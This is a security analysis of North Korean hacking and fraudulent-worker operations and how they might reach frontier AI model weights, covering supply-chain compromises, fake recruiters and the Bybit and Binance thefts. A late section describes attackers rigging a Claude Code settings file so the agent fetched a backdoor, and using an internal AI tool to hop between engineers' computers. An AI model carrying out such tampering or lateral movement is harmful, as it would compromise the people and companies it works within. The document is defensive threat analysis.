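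This arrangement gets around several defences that work well against ordinary hackers, because the company itself issues the laptop and the account. If the company uses physical login keys, it issues one of those too.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes one such network. From about 2021 to October 2024, it used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, many of them in the Fortune 500. Kejia Wang, who managed the American side, received nine years in prison. Zhenxing Wang, one of the helpers who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes, received seven years and eight months. North Korea earned more than $5 million, and the Wangs and four other helpers shared almost $700,000.

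Prosecutions have not stopped the scheme. In September 2026 federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices (Greig 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Prosecutors also charged two Americans with helping workers earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies. The FBI says the North Koreans now pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to send out applications, sit interviews and even do the work. The North Koreans also pay Americans to appear on camera, give fingerprints and take drug tests. In-person checks are therefore less reliable than they sound, unless the employer also confirms that the person it checked is the one doing the job.

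Most applications fail. Nisos, a security firm, began investigating one group after a suspected member applied there for a remote job as an AI architect. Between late 2024 and 2025 the group sent at least 166,893 applications, took part in more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 offers (Lagonsin, 2026, *North Korea IT fraud cell flooded US firms with 167,000 bids*). That is about one offer for every 2,200 applications and one for every 285 interviews. The security firm Recorded Future tracked another group that sent up to 60 applications a day under at least 22 invented identities (Salivio, 2026, *North Korean-linked fraud targets 1,100 remote jobs*).

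The low success rate hardly matters to applicants who want a salary, because any employer will do and applying takes almost no effort. The US Treasury estimates that the scheme earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In an earlier case against fourteen North Koreans, the Justice Department alleged that superiors had ordered some of the workers to earn at least $10,000 a month each.

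### When the workers steal

Some workers also steal from their employers. The fourteen in that case allegedly stole source code from several companies and threatened to publish it unless they were paid. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) confirms that workers have carried out such threats after being discovered. It also describes workers who copied whole collections of company code to their personal accounts. Honest programmers sometimes do this too, which makes the theft harder to recognise.

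Others have stolen cryptocurrency, as in the Munchables theft. Prosecutors have also charged four North Koreans with taking more than $900,000 from two companies that employed them, CIO Dive reported in 2025.

The case closest to a theft from an AI developer involved the Wangs' network. Between January and April 2024, a conspirator abroad used a company laptop to open files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen data included technical information subject to American arms export controls. A North Korean scheme can therefore obtain valuable technical secrets as well as wages. But the conspirator could open these files from one laptop, and a developer that meets even RAND's SL2 keeps its weights off laptops.

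*Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, November 2026) describes companies where any new account could open sensitive files. The security firm Material Security had found suspected North Koreans being onboarded at some of them. A worker there would need no hacking skill to steal those files, so thefts from such companies are weak evidence of what the same person could do at Anthropic or OpenAI.

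### What AI companies have reported

Google, the frontier AI developer that makes Gemini, told reporters in May 2025 that it had seen North Koreans applying for its jobs, according to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025). It is less clear whether any frontier developer has hired one. Nine security officials told Axios that they had yet to meet a Fortune 500 company that had not mistakenly hired a North Korean. The Fortune 500 includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company. But the officials were speaking from experience, and nobody has surveyed all 500 companies.

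Amazon said that it had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from jobs between April 2024 and December 2025, according to Newser's *Amazon* (2025). A year later, DiMolfetta's *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (2026) reported that the figure was nearly 3,900. If both figures count the same thing, the monthly rate doubled from about 90 to about 180. Better detection could explain part of the increase, and neither figure includes applicants whom Amazon failed to recognise. Amazon's hiring matters for the security of Anthropic's weights as well as Amazon's own, because customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud.

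AI developers also encounter the scheme as suppliers of the models these workers use. Anthropic (2025) found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies. They used it to invent professional histories, pass coding tests and do the work, according to a fuller statement quoted by Cyber Daily. Such workers previously needed specialised training. With a capable model, North Korea can use people who have much less training, and an employer learns little from a coding test that the applicant takes at home.

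OpenAI banned accounts over similar activity twice in 2025. In the second case, OpenAI (2025) said it could not establish where the users came from, but that their behaviour matched what others had attributed to North Korea.

The companies have also acted against false recruiters. Hutchins reports that Anthropic banned several North Korean hackers before they could send Claude any prompts, because it already knew who they were. After Expel's warning, Cursor blocked the user and the internet addresses involved. OpenAI found only a small number of accounts connected with HexagonalRodent. It said they had mostly asked about subjects with legitimate uses, such as password recovery, and that its models had refused or redirected the more openly malicious requests. OpenAI could see only what the hackers did with its own products, which may be why its account sounds milder than Expel's description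 of a group that relied heavily on AI.

### How close an employee is to the weights

Neither scheme gives a thief the weights directly. Most people at a frontier developer, including many of its programmers, don't need to read the weights, so a thief who controls one of their accounts gets internal messages, documents and perhaps some code. The engineers who train models, run the servers or manage the storage work more closely with the weights, but at Anthropic a colleague has to approve their requests for access.

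A hacker posing as a recruiter can choose whom to approach. Many engineers describe their work on LinkedIn, so the hacker could look for the few who run an AI developer's training systems and approach only them. AI engineers are also used to hearing from recruiters, and an extremely generous offer would not surprise them.

The developer's best protection is its control over work computers. Anthropic allows only approved software on them, which should stop most of the programs that Mandiant found. This may be less effective against malware hidden in a coding test, because that malware runs inside tools that the engineer needs and the company has approved. An engineer who opens the test at home exposes a less protected computer, but Anthropic's login keys and location checks should make a password stolen there useless by itself, so the hackers would still have to get from the home computer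 to the work one.

North Korean hackers have repeatedly posed as recruiters to target software engineers, including those at Binance, which knew about the attempts. The same skill would be useful against frontier AI developers, which employ the same kind of people, using the same sites and tools. No published case shows the tactic succeeding against a frontier developer's engineer, but it would be unwise to assume that all of them would refuse every approach. A successful approach would give the hackers access to one person's computer and accounts.

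North Korean remote workers would find it harder to get a job with access to a frontier model's weights than to get just any remote job. One offer in 2,200 applications is enough for someone who will take any job, but very few jobs give access to the weights, and many strong candidates apply for them. A developer can also interview finalists in person and expect the same people to work in the office afterwards, and a laptop farm can't get around that. Contractors may face weaker checks. Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* reports that, according to an FBI official in July 2026, one operative had done remote contract work inside a US federal agency. But contractors usually have less access to the weights than staff do.

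North Korean workers who get hired can go undetected for a long time. Axios notes that one cryptocurrency startup unknowingly employed North Koreans for almost two years. Someone who did good work for that long at an AI developer could move to a more sensitive team or ask for more access, and would then be the kind of insider that Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not claim to stop. No public case shows a North Korean worker gaining access to a closely guarded secret this way. Their skill at getting hired under false names would only partly help them at a careful AI developer, because they have shown it mainly at companies that were easier to join and gave new staff more access.

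## Getting in through software the victim trusts

Even an engineer who ignores every message from strangers will still run code that strangers wrote. Programmers build most modern software from packages, which are pieces of code that volunteers or companies publish for others to use. A package usually relies on other packages, called its dependencies, so installing one can bring in dozens that nobody at the engineer's company has looked at.

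At least three North Korean units have carried out successful supply-chain attacks, which exploit victims' trust in the software they use. In March 2026, one of these units got malicious code to run in an automated process at OpenAI, apparently without meaning to.

### 3CX: one poisoned program leads to another

More than 600,000 organisations use 3CX's software for phone and video calls. The attack on 3CX began at an unrelated company, Trading Technologies, whose X_TRADER program let banks and their clients trade futures. Trading Technologies had retired X_TRADER in April 2020 but left it on its website. By November 2021 hackers had put malware in the program and signed it with the company's digital certificate, which computers use to check that software comes from its stated maker. According to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*,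 97 people had downloaded the infected version by late July 2022.

One of them was a 3CX employee, who installed it on a personal computer. According to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, the malware gave the hackers full control of the computer, and they stole the employee's work login. Two days after the infection, they used the login to enter 3CX's network through the VPN, which lets staff connect from outside. They collected more credentials and moved from machine to machine until they reached the build servers, which turn source code into 3CX's finished Windows and Mac apps. Once the hackers controlled these servers, 3CX itself signed their malware and sent it to its customers.

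Customers began downloading the infected app in March 2023. It first collected basic details about each computer and its user's browsing history, which helped the hackers choose whom to attack further. In Securelist's *Not just an infostealer*, the security firm Kaspersky found the hackers' main backdoor on fewer than ten machines and noted their particular interest in cryptocurrency companies. MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* also lists defence companies among the later targets. Security firms spotted the malware within weeks, and Mandiant had no evidence that the hackers had stolen any cryptocurrency by then.

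Trading Technologies objected to the term "supply-chain attack" because it had never supplied 3CX and could think of no reason why a 3CX employee would want a retired trading program. That makes the hackers look more opportunistic, since they could hardly have planned to reach 3CX this way. They had probably put malware in X_TRADER to reach people in finance, then noticed that one of their 97 possible victims had powerful access at a software company. A similar attack could happen to infect an engineer at an AI developer.

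The hackers also stayed hidden in 3CX's network for at least about two months before the poisoned app went out, and possibly for more than seven, since the employee installed X_TRADER during 2022. Their way in would be harder to repeat at a frontier developer. They needed only a login stolen from a home computer to enter 3CX's network, and Anthropic's login keys and location checks should prevent that.

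### JumpCloud: 200,000 customers and a handful of targets

JumpCloud manages logins and computers for other companies. Its software runs on customers' machines and carries out JumpCloud's instructions. In June 2023 North Korean hackers sent that software their own instructions. SC Media reported that Mandiant linked the hackers to UNC4899, the unit the FBI calls TraderTraitor.

*June 20 Incident Details and Remediation* (Phan, 2023), by JumpCloud's security chief, describes how the hackers tricked a JumpCloud software engineer into downloading malware to a company laptop on 20 June, which gave them a developer's access to the company's systems. By 22 June they had moved to other systems and scheduled jobs to run later. JumpCloud's security tools raised an alarm early on 23 June. The company cut off the engineer's account and replaced the credentials it knew the hackers had taken.

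One of the scheduled jobs ran anyway, on 27 June. JumpCloud noticed it that day but saw no sign of harm to customers. It did not find until 5 July that the hackers had altered a database on 27 June so that certain customers' computers would download malware. The change affected fewer than ten devices at fewer than five organisations. Phan's *Incident Details* (2023) puts the number of organisations using JumpCloud at more than 200,000. One victim was an American software company, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant*.

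JumpCloud's defenders reacted quickly by most standards, but the hackers still reached their targets because cutting off an account does not stop what its user has already started. The hackers' precision is just as important for judging the threat to AI developers. They knew which customers they wanted and found a supplier with control over those customers' computers. The same unit later robbed the exchange Bybit through its wallet supplier, Safe{Wallet}, and a tampered coding tool played a part in the Binance theft.

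A frontier developer also has suppliers whose software can control its machines, such as device managers, security products and cloud services. Anthropic's rule that employees' devices may run only approved software offers little protection against an attack through a supplier, because the company would have approved the supplier's software. Suppliers may also be easier to break into than the developer, and each one gives the hackers more engineers they could deceive.

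### Axios: two weeks of deception and three hours online

Axios is a JavaScript package that programs use to send and fetch data over the web. Programmers and automated systems download it more than 100 million times a week. In March 2026, hackers took it over by deceiving the volunteer mainly responsible for maintaining it.

Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, passed on the maintainer's published account of the deception to a mailing list for security specialists. The hackers posed as the founder of a real company, copying the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited the maintainer to a workspace on Slack, a messaging service for teams, where they had made profiles for the company's supposed staff and for other open-source maintainers. They then arranged a video call on Microsoft Teams with what looked like a group of people. During the call, the maintainer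 saw a message saying that something on their computer was out of date, and installed the supposed update. It was malware that gave the hackers control of the computer and, through it, the account that published Axios.

This closely resembles the rigged Zoom call that Inman and Hernandez had described, and the maintainer noticed the similarity afterwards. UNC1069 had adapted a trick for robbing cryptocurrency firms and used it on an unpaid programmer whose code runs inside thousands of companies.

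On 30 March the hackers published a new package called plain-crypto-js. At 00:21 UTC the next day, they released Axios version 1.14.1, altered to also install a malicious version of plain-crypto-js. About 40 minutes later they released version 0.30.4, from an older line of Axios, with the same change. Outsiders detected the malware around 01:00 and began reporting it on the project's page, but the hackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. Another Axios contributor noticed the deletions, warned users and contacted npm, the service that distributes JavaScript packages. npm removed both versions at 03:15, almost three hours after the first appeared.

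At its usual rate, Axios would have had about 1.7 million downloads in those three hours, although many would have been of older, clean versions. Tens of thousands of other packages depend on Axios and could pass the poisoned version on. The malware ran automatically during installation, put a backdoor on the computer and then tried to delete its traces. The backdoor contacted the hackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions.

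Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attributed the Axios attack to UNC1069 because the backdoor was a new version of one the group had used before and because some of the servers and connections matched its earlier operations. Amazon also blames North Korea. In July 2026 it attributed the poisoning of Axios and three other JavaScript packages, typo-crypto, debug and chalk, to one group (Loupia, 2026, *Amazon attribue plusieurs cyberattaques contre npm à un même groupe de hackers*), which it calls Sapphire Sleet (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Amazon Links Four npm Supply-Chain Attacks to North Korea’s Sapphire Sleet*). Microsoft uses the same name and says that the group overlaps with UNC1069.

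### What the poisoned version reached at OpenAI

OpenAI signs its Mac apps using an automated job on GitHub, where programmers store code and run such jobs. On 31 March this job downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. OpenAI disclosed this ten days later in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The job had access to the certificate that identifies OpenAI's Mac software as genuine, and to the material for notarization, a check by Apple that programs normally need before a Mac will open them without a warning. OpenAI used the certificate for its ChatGPT desktop app, its Atlas browser and two versions of Codex, its coding agent.

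The hackers could have used a copy of the certificate to make their own software look like OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that they probably did not get one, partly because of when the malware ran and when the job received the certificate, but it treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm, published new versions of its apps under a new certificate and worked with Apple to block further notarization under the old one. It also checked every past notarization and found no unexpected ones. OpenAI scheduled the old certificate's full revocation for 8 May, which gave users about a month to update before Macs would block new downloads and first launches of the old apps.

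OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. Passwords and the keys that customers use to reach its models were not affected.

The company traced the incident to two faults in the job's configuration. First, the job identified an outside component by a floating tag, a label that can point to different code from one day to the next, instead of by a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. Second, the job lacked a minimum release age, a setting that makes a computer ignore any package until it has been public for a certain time. A four-hour minimum would have kept out the poisoned Axios. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) advises companies to wait at least 24 hours.

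The hackers poisoned a package that anyone could download, rather than singling out OpenAI. Google alone helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. OpenAI would have avoided the attack if its job had run a few hours later. The hackers may not have realised where their code was running. GitHub can run such jobs on temporary machines that it deletes afterwards, and if OpenAI used one of those, the hackers had only minutes to notice.

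This is still the closest documented contact between North Korean hackers and a frontier developer's systems. It is good evidence that they can get code to run at such a company, but very weak evidence about how much further into its systems they could get, because they do not seem to have tried.

Another attack shows more clearly how far such malware can get. In May 2026 somebody put malware into TanStack, another set of JavaScript packages, and it infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI does not attribute this attack to North Korea. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware got into some internal code repositories that the two employees could open and took a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had used these credentials or taken any code. But the repositories contained signing certificates,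 so the company had to replace those again, this time for its Windows and phone apps as well.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI decided to impose a minimum release age more widely. It was still rolling this out when much the same kind of attack occurred six weeks later, in May, and the two infected devices did not yet have the setting.

### Mastra: a tool for building AI agents

Mastra is an open-source framework for building AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks. On 17 June 2026, hackers added malicious code to more than 140 of its packages. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack with high confidence to the North Korean group Sapphire Sleet, based on the servers the hackers used and their behaviour after they got in.

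The attackers first took over the account of a maintainer who could publish across the whole Mastra project. They also published a harmless imitation of dayjs, a popular package for handling dates, and added malware to it about 18 hours later. Nineteen minutes after that, new versions of the Mastra packages that installed the imitation started to appear. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports 141 such packages in 45 minutes.

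Microsoft's monitoring detected the first poisoned Mastra version eight minutes after its release. It looked odd because the project's automated system had published all earlier versions, but a person had published this one by hand from an account with an anonymous email address. Mastra's public code also contained nothing to explain the change.

Installing a poisoned package let the hackers run any code they liked on the computer. The malware checked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet and copied the browser history. It also listed the installed programs, which would help the hackers recognise valuable machines. On some machines, the hackers then took control manually, installed a second backdoor and gave themselves the highest level of access.

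People who build AI agents often have source code and credentials for AI services on their computers, but the automated part of this attack still searched for wallets. That suggests the group still wanted cryptocurrency and saw AI engineers as more people who might own it. The group could have used the same tools to look for something else. Most Mastra users build products on other companies' models and have no frontier weights to steal.

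Other hackers have shown more interest in AI software as a way into companies. In early 2026 a group called TeamPCP put malicious code in LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models, and Trivy, a security scanner. Larsen and colleagues attribute these attacks to a different group from UNC1069. Vanderlee and Carrera report that Google's investigators saw TeamPCP try to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks. TeamPCP sold what it stole or shared it with extortion gangs, so North Korea or others could in principle have bought some of the stolen credentials.

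### From a build server to the weights

The job that signs OpenAI's Mac app does not need the model weights, because they are not part of the app. A thief who controlled that job would have had the signing certificate and any other credentials the job could read. To reach the weights, the thief would have had to use one of those credentials to get into another system, then get past the approvals and network barriers around the weights. A careful company gives each job only the credentials it needs, so the thief might have had only the certificate.

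The build server could also help a thief indirectly, as it did at 3CX. Programmers let Codex read and change their code, so a poisoned version would be a powerful tool against them, and OpenAI's own engineers presumably use it. But a stolen certificate would not have been enough, because the hackers would also have had to get the fake Codex onto those engineers' computers. OpenAI found that nobody had changed the versions it published.

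How much a poisoned dependency threatens the weights depends mostly on where it runs:

| Where the poisoned code runs | What it could reach directly | Main remaining obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Server that builds apps | App code, signing certificates | Getting credentials for other systems, then everything below |
| Engineer's laptop | The engineer's accounts and the code they can open | A colleague's approval, the interface in front of the weights |
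| Inference server | The weights of the model it runs | Getting the weights out |
| Training cluster | The weights in training and possibly saved versions | Getting the weights out |

In the last two places, the thief could skip most of the work of getting from a laptop to the weights, because any package that a training or inference program loads normally gets the same permission to read the weights as the program. The rule that a second employee must approve access would not help much, because it applies when a person asks for the weights, and the developer already approved this program's access when it set up the system.

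The thief would still have to communicate with the malware. The Axios backdoor would have been useless in a cluster that cannot open connections to unknown addresses, because it could not have received instructions. Vanderlee and Carrera recommend this restriction for build servers too. Inference servers have to exchange data with the outside world, but a developer can route all that traffic through a few gateways and monitor them closely.

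No published case shows North Korean malware in a frontier developer's training or inference systems. The Axios and Mastra attacks involved packages for JavaScript, which programmers use mainly for websites and apps, whereas most AI research uses Python. This is only limited reassurance, because The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes a recent campaign in which the security firm SafeDep found a malicious Python program in 375 repositories.

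AI researchers also download models, which most programmers do not. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes models, shared freely in 2023 and early 2024, that could open a backdoor on any machine that loaded them. Google does not link these models to North Korea. Coding agents are another weak point, because they can add packages to a project without anyone checking them closely. In a case that Vanderlee and Carrera cite, North Korean hackers published malicious cryptocurrency-themed packages, and a coding agent helped add one to a legitimate trading project.

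Attacks on open-source packages take few resources but attract attention quickly. That is acceptable to thieves who want to empty wallets within hours. Someone after model weights would probably need much longer to find and copy them, but security teams start searching their networks for the malware after an attack like the one on Axios. Package services have also become stricter. Since July 2026, npm has by default blocked packages from running code during installation, which both the Axios and Mastra attacks relied on. Dependabot, a tool that proposes package updates, now waits three days before suggesting a new version.

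These changes do much less against attacks like those on 3CX and JumpCloud, in which the malware or malicious instructions came from a supplier's own systems. Vanderlee and Carrera consider such attacks rare and say they usually take more planning and resources than poisoning an open-source package. Such attacks are also quieter, and a state seeking a particular company's weights would have the most reason to attempt them. North Korea has carried out at least three, counting the one through Safe{Wallet}.

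North Korea's skill at getting in through trusted software would therefore help it gain entry for a theft of weights. Its hackers' code has already run in an OpenAI process, and they have separately gone through a supplier to reach a few chosen companies. They are not publicly known to have chosen a frontier developer as a target and reached it through a supplier. Whether they could place code directly in a system that reads the weights is untested.

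## From an engineer's laptop to a guarded system

Whether the hackers deceive an engineer or tamper with the engineer's software, they gain control of one person's computer, which rarely holds anything worth a billion dollars. The two largest cryptocurrency thefts on record, from Bybit in February 2025 and from Binance in October 2026, are the best evidence of how North Korean hackers get from such a computer to a company's closely guarded systems.

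### Bybit: seventeen days inside a supplier

The hackers robbed a Bybit cold wallet that required several people to approve each transfer. The approvers used Safe{Wallet}, an outside company's service, whose website showed them each proposed transfer before they signed it with their own keys. The hackers changed that website instead of breaking into Bybit's network.

*Bit ByBit*, by the security company Elastic, gives a day-by-day chronology that draws on investigations by Sygnia, Mandiant and other firms. Elastic also rebuilt the early stages of the attack in a laboratory, so parts of its account describe what the hackers could have done rather than what investigators found they did.

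On 2 February 2025, the hackers registered a web address for the server that would control their malware. Two days later, a Safe developer ran a stock-trading program on a Mac. The program was an altered copy of a genuine open-source project. It fetched share prices, but it could also receive malicious instructions from the hackers' server, which gave them control of the computer. How they persuaded the developer to run it is still unknown, but Elastic thinks they probably made contact through a networking or messaging service, as in earlier operations.

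Safe ran its website on Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The developer had logged in with a password and a second check, and AWS had issued session tokens that stayed valid for 12 hours. The hackers copied a token and the developer's access keys from the Mac. By 5 February they were inside Safe's AWS account as the developer, without having to pass the second check themselves.

They then tried to register their own login device under the developer's name, which would have let them log in whenever they liked. AWS blocked the attempt because a temporary token of that kind cannot change login settings.

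The attackers stayed for another two weeks, far longer than a single 12-hour token would have allowed. They presumably kept copying fresh tokens from the infected Mac as the developer logged in, or found a second foothold inside AWS. Elastic mentions some sign of a second foothold but has no details. The refusal inconvenienced the attackers but did not end the intrusion.

The hackers explored Safe's AWS account until 17 February and found the storage that held the website's files. Investigators later confirmed that something inside the account was communicating with the hackers' server on that day. By 19 February, the Wayback Machine, which saves copies of public web pages, had recorded a version of Safe's site that contained malicious code. The code acted only on transactions from Bybit's cold wallet and from one address that the hackers controlled, presumably to test it.

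On 21 February Bybit's signers opened what looked like a routine transaction. The malicious code changed the transaction while the page still showed them a harmless version. They approved it, and the hackers took about 400,000 ether, worth about $1.5 billion. A Wayback Machine copy of the page from the same day no longer contains the code, so the hackers had already removed it.

Bybit's rule that several people must sign was sound, and nobody stole the signers' keys. But the signers all relied on the same website. If Bybit had required twice as many signers, the extra ones would have seen the same false page.

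It is harder to judge how well Safe had guarded the site. Elastic says nobody has disclosed the developer's permissions in AWS or the steps Safe normally took to publish a change. If one developer could overwrite the live site without a colleague's review, the hackers could have altered it fairly easily once they had the token.

### Binance: three engineers and a signing service

The theft from Binance took longer and involved more people. Binance (2026) published its initial findings on 3 November, five days after the theft. The hackers used the computers of three employees, whom Binance calls Engineers A, B and C. A and C worked on the exchange's wallets, while B was a software engineer elsewhere in the company.

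In June 2026 the first engineer, Engineer A, used a search engine to find a popular AI coding tool to install and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a person familiar with the incident as saying that an advertisement placed the malicious version above the real one in the search results.

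Binance's security team noticed and did what would normally be enough, replacing A's computer and changing all the related credentials. But the hackers had learned what A's job was and who else worked on the wallets, and changing credentials could not take that knowledge away.

In September someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B on a genuine recruitment site, where B's profile mentioned Binance. B had a live video interview with a supposed personnel officer, who shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. The second interview was with the supposed chief executive of a nonexistent company. Near the end, the interviewer told B to download an assignment onto a work computer.

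*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that setting up the assignment started the malware. The malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version, and B's endpoint security tools failed to detect it. Binance calls this "zero-day malware", apparently meaning malware that was new to its defences. The term does not mean that the hackers had found an unknown software flaw.

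Engineer B did not have access to the wallets. On 20 October the hackers used B's computer to get into an internal AI tool, and used the tool to take over the computers of Engineers A and C. Neither Muncaster nor Reuters explains how the tool allowed this, and Binance is keeping some technical details confidential so that other attackers cannot use them. A tool that can run commands on many employees' machines, or change code that they all use, would have been enough.

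Engineer A was therefore hacked twice in about four months, the second time on a replacement computer with new credentials. The hackers found a token on the replacement that let its holder deploy containers, which companies use to start software on their servers. A container packages a program with everything it needs to run.

On 29 October, between 17:15 and 19:56, the hackers logged in to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's credential to deploy a container, and ran a malicious script. This let them use an internal service that signs transfers for Binance's wallets. The service signed transfers that had never gone through the normal withdrawal process.

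| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:05–20:09 | Five hot wallets sent the hackers 233.46 million XRP |
| Soon afterwards | Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and began to investigate |
| 20:24 | One transaction took about $2.5 billion from an Ethereum hot wallet called Binance 14 |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, became final |
| 00:10 the next day | Binance cancelled the hackers' control of Binance 14 |

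Other hot wallets sent about 970,500 SOL, 44.2 million OP and 18,270 bitcoin. By Binance's count, the total was about $6.34 billion.

Ethereum lets the owner of an account delegate some of its powers to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The hackers had the service sign 50 transactions to delegate such powers to their own contract. The contract could then move money out of the wallet without further help from Binance's computers, and it kept working when Binance suspended withdrawals.

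Binance could not cancel the delegation quickly. The wallet used multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold part of a signing key and produce signatures together, so a thief who breaks into one of them does not get the whole key. The staff had no complete key at hand either, so they had to devise a special procedure to revoke the permission. The arrangement protected the key from being copied but did not stop an intruder who could request signatures.

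### Where the accounts of the Binance theft differ

Binance's account changed in the first week. *Security Incident Update*, from the early hours of 30 October, mentioned only one engineer's laptop and a container, and said there was no evidence that a private key had leaked. The report of 3 November still included the container and added two more engineers, the false interviews and the AI tool. The change is not suspicious in itself, because a company that is still investigating will naturally know more after five days than after six hours.

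Blockaid, a blockchain security firm, disagreed about the key. FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese version of Blockaid's analysis, reports that the attacker had a leaked copy of Binance 14's private key and used it to sign the delegation. Blockaid's systems raised an alarm less than two minutes after the $2.5 billion left, and Blockaid concluded within 11 minutes that the key had leaked.

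Binance's version is more likely. A signature on a public blockchain looks the same whether a thief made it with a stolen key or tricked a signing service into making it, so an outside firm could not have told the difference from the blockchain alone. The hackers also took XRP, SOL and bitcoin, which are on separate blockchains, and the key to one Ethereum wallet would not have opened those wallets. Access to a service that signs for all of them would explain all the thefts. However, Binance has an interest in saying that its keys were safe, and the outside reviews it has commissioned may still find errors in its version.

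The sums also differ. Blockaid counted at least $5.5 billion on the first day, but its list of blockchains leaves out those for XRP and SOL, which probably explains some of the gap.

Press accounts that the hackers were still taking money nearly four hours after they began are accurate but a little misleading. The last transfer had been waiting on the network for some time before it was finalized at 23:56, and one transaction at 20:24 took almost 40% of the total.

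According to Binance, the AI tool got the hackers only as far as two engineers' computers, and they still needed A's credential and the signing service. Constantin (2026), however, opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets.

### TraderTraitor in other companies' clouds

TraderTraitor has used similar methods for much smaller sums. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* for the second half of 2025 describes two intrusions that started on LinkedIn and Telegram, where the hackers offered employees freelance programming work. Both employees ran malicious containers on their computers. The hackers then searched those computers for credentials to the employers' cloud systems.

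At one employer that used Google Cloud, a second login check stopped the hackers at first. They discovered that the employee's account had administrator rights over the whole project, so they switched the check off, got into the systems they wanted and immediately switched it back on to avoid notice.

The other employer used AWS. The hackers found long-lasting access keys in a file on the employee's computer, but the keys did not permit any sensitive actions. They probably went back for the employee's session cookies, which gave them administrator rights, and used those rights to replace JavaScript files with malicious ones that interfered with cryptocurrency transactions. Both victims lost several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

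The AWS case closely resembles what happened at Safe, so the Bybit theft was not an isolated incident. The Google Cloud case is more worrying for an AI developer. A stronger login check would not have helped the victim, because one compromised account could remove it. RAND's SL4 moves the most important restrictions into hardware partly so that administrators cannot remove them.

In all four operations, the hackers eventually held an account or credential with enough access to carry out the theft. They kept going when one credential failed. At Safe, they carried on with tokens after failing to register a device, and at the AWS customer, they switched to cookies after keys failed. A defender who blocks the first attempt probably gains some time and possibly an alert.

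### Claude Code as a way to reach colleagues

Another North Korean unit has found a way to spread from one engineer to others through an AI coding agent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, reports several break-ins at cryptocurrency organisations by UNC1069, the unit behind the Axios attack.

The break-ins began, as usual, with false recruiter profiles. According to *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026), the profile photos were recognisably AI-generated, and the hackers then used the group's familiar trick of a fake meeting page, this time with a supposed diagnostic script for the victim to run.

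Once inside, the hackers went to the victims' internal code repositories, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). Programmers there used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can read and change code and run commands on a programmer's computer. A project can include a settings file that makes Claude Code behave the same way for everyone on the project. The hackers changed this file so that Claude Code automatically downloaded a backdoor, which Google calls SOMBERMEME, whenever a programmer opened the project in it.

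The hackers had also named their GitHub access tokens after Microsoft Copilot, another AI coding assistant. In a list of tokens, one with that name would look like something the company had set up itself.

The hackers used an ordinary feature of Anthropic's product and did not need to break into the company. They could use the feature only because they had already gained permission to change the victims' code. Programmers could infect one another through shared projects long before coding agents existed, but an agent makes this easier because it starts work with the programmer's own access, and few people read its settings file before they open a project.

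Hackers used Binance's internal AI tool for the same purpose, but in a different way. In both operations, the hackers had access to one employee's computer and used an AI system shared by several employees to reach another employee's computer. The two cases involved different North Korean units and came to light within two weeks of each other, but it is too early to say how common the method is.

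### What the intrusions have in common

| | Bybit | Binance | Claude Code tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First computer | A Safe developer's Mac | Engineer B's work computer | Computers of employees who ran a fake diagnostic script |
| Rights the hackers inherited | The developer's access to AWS | Engineer A's right to deploy containers | An employee's right to change internal code |
| Approved system that did the work | Safe's website, which deceived Bybit's signers | The AI tool, then the signing service | Claude Code |

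At each company, the hackers took over a trusted engineer's permissions and then got a trusted system to carry out the damaging step. They did not break any encryption. The published accounts do not mention a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day) in any of the guarded systems, and even the largest theft apparently did not need one at the point where the money left.

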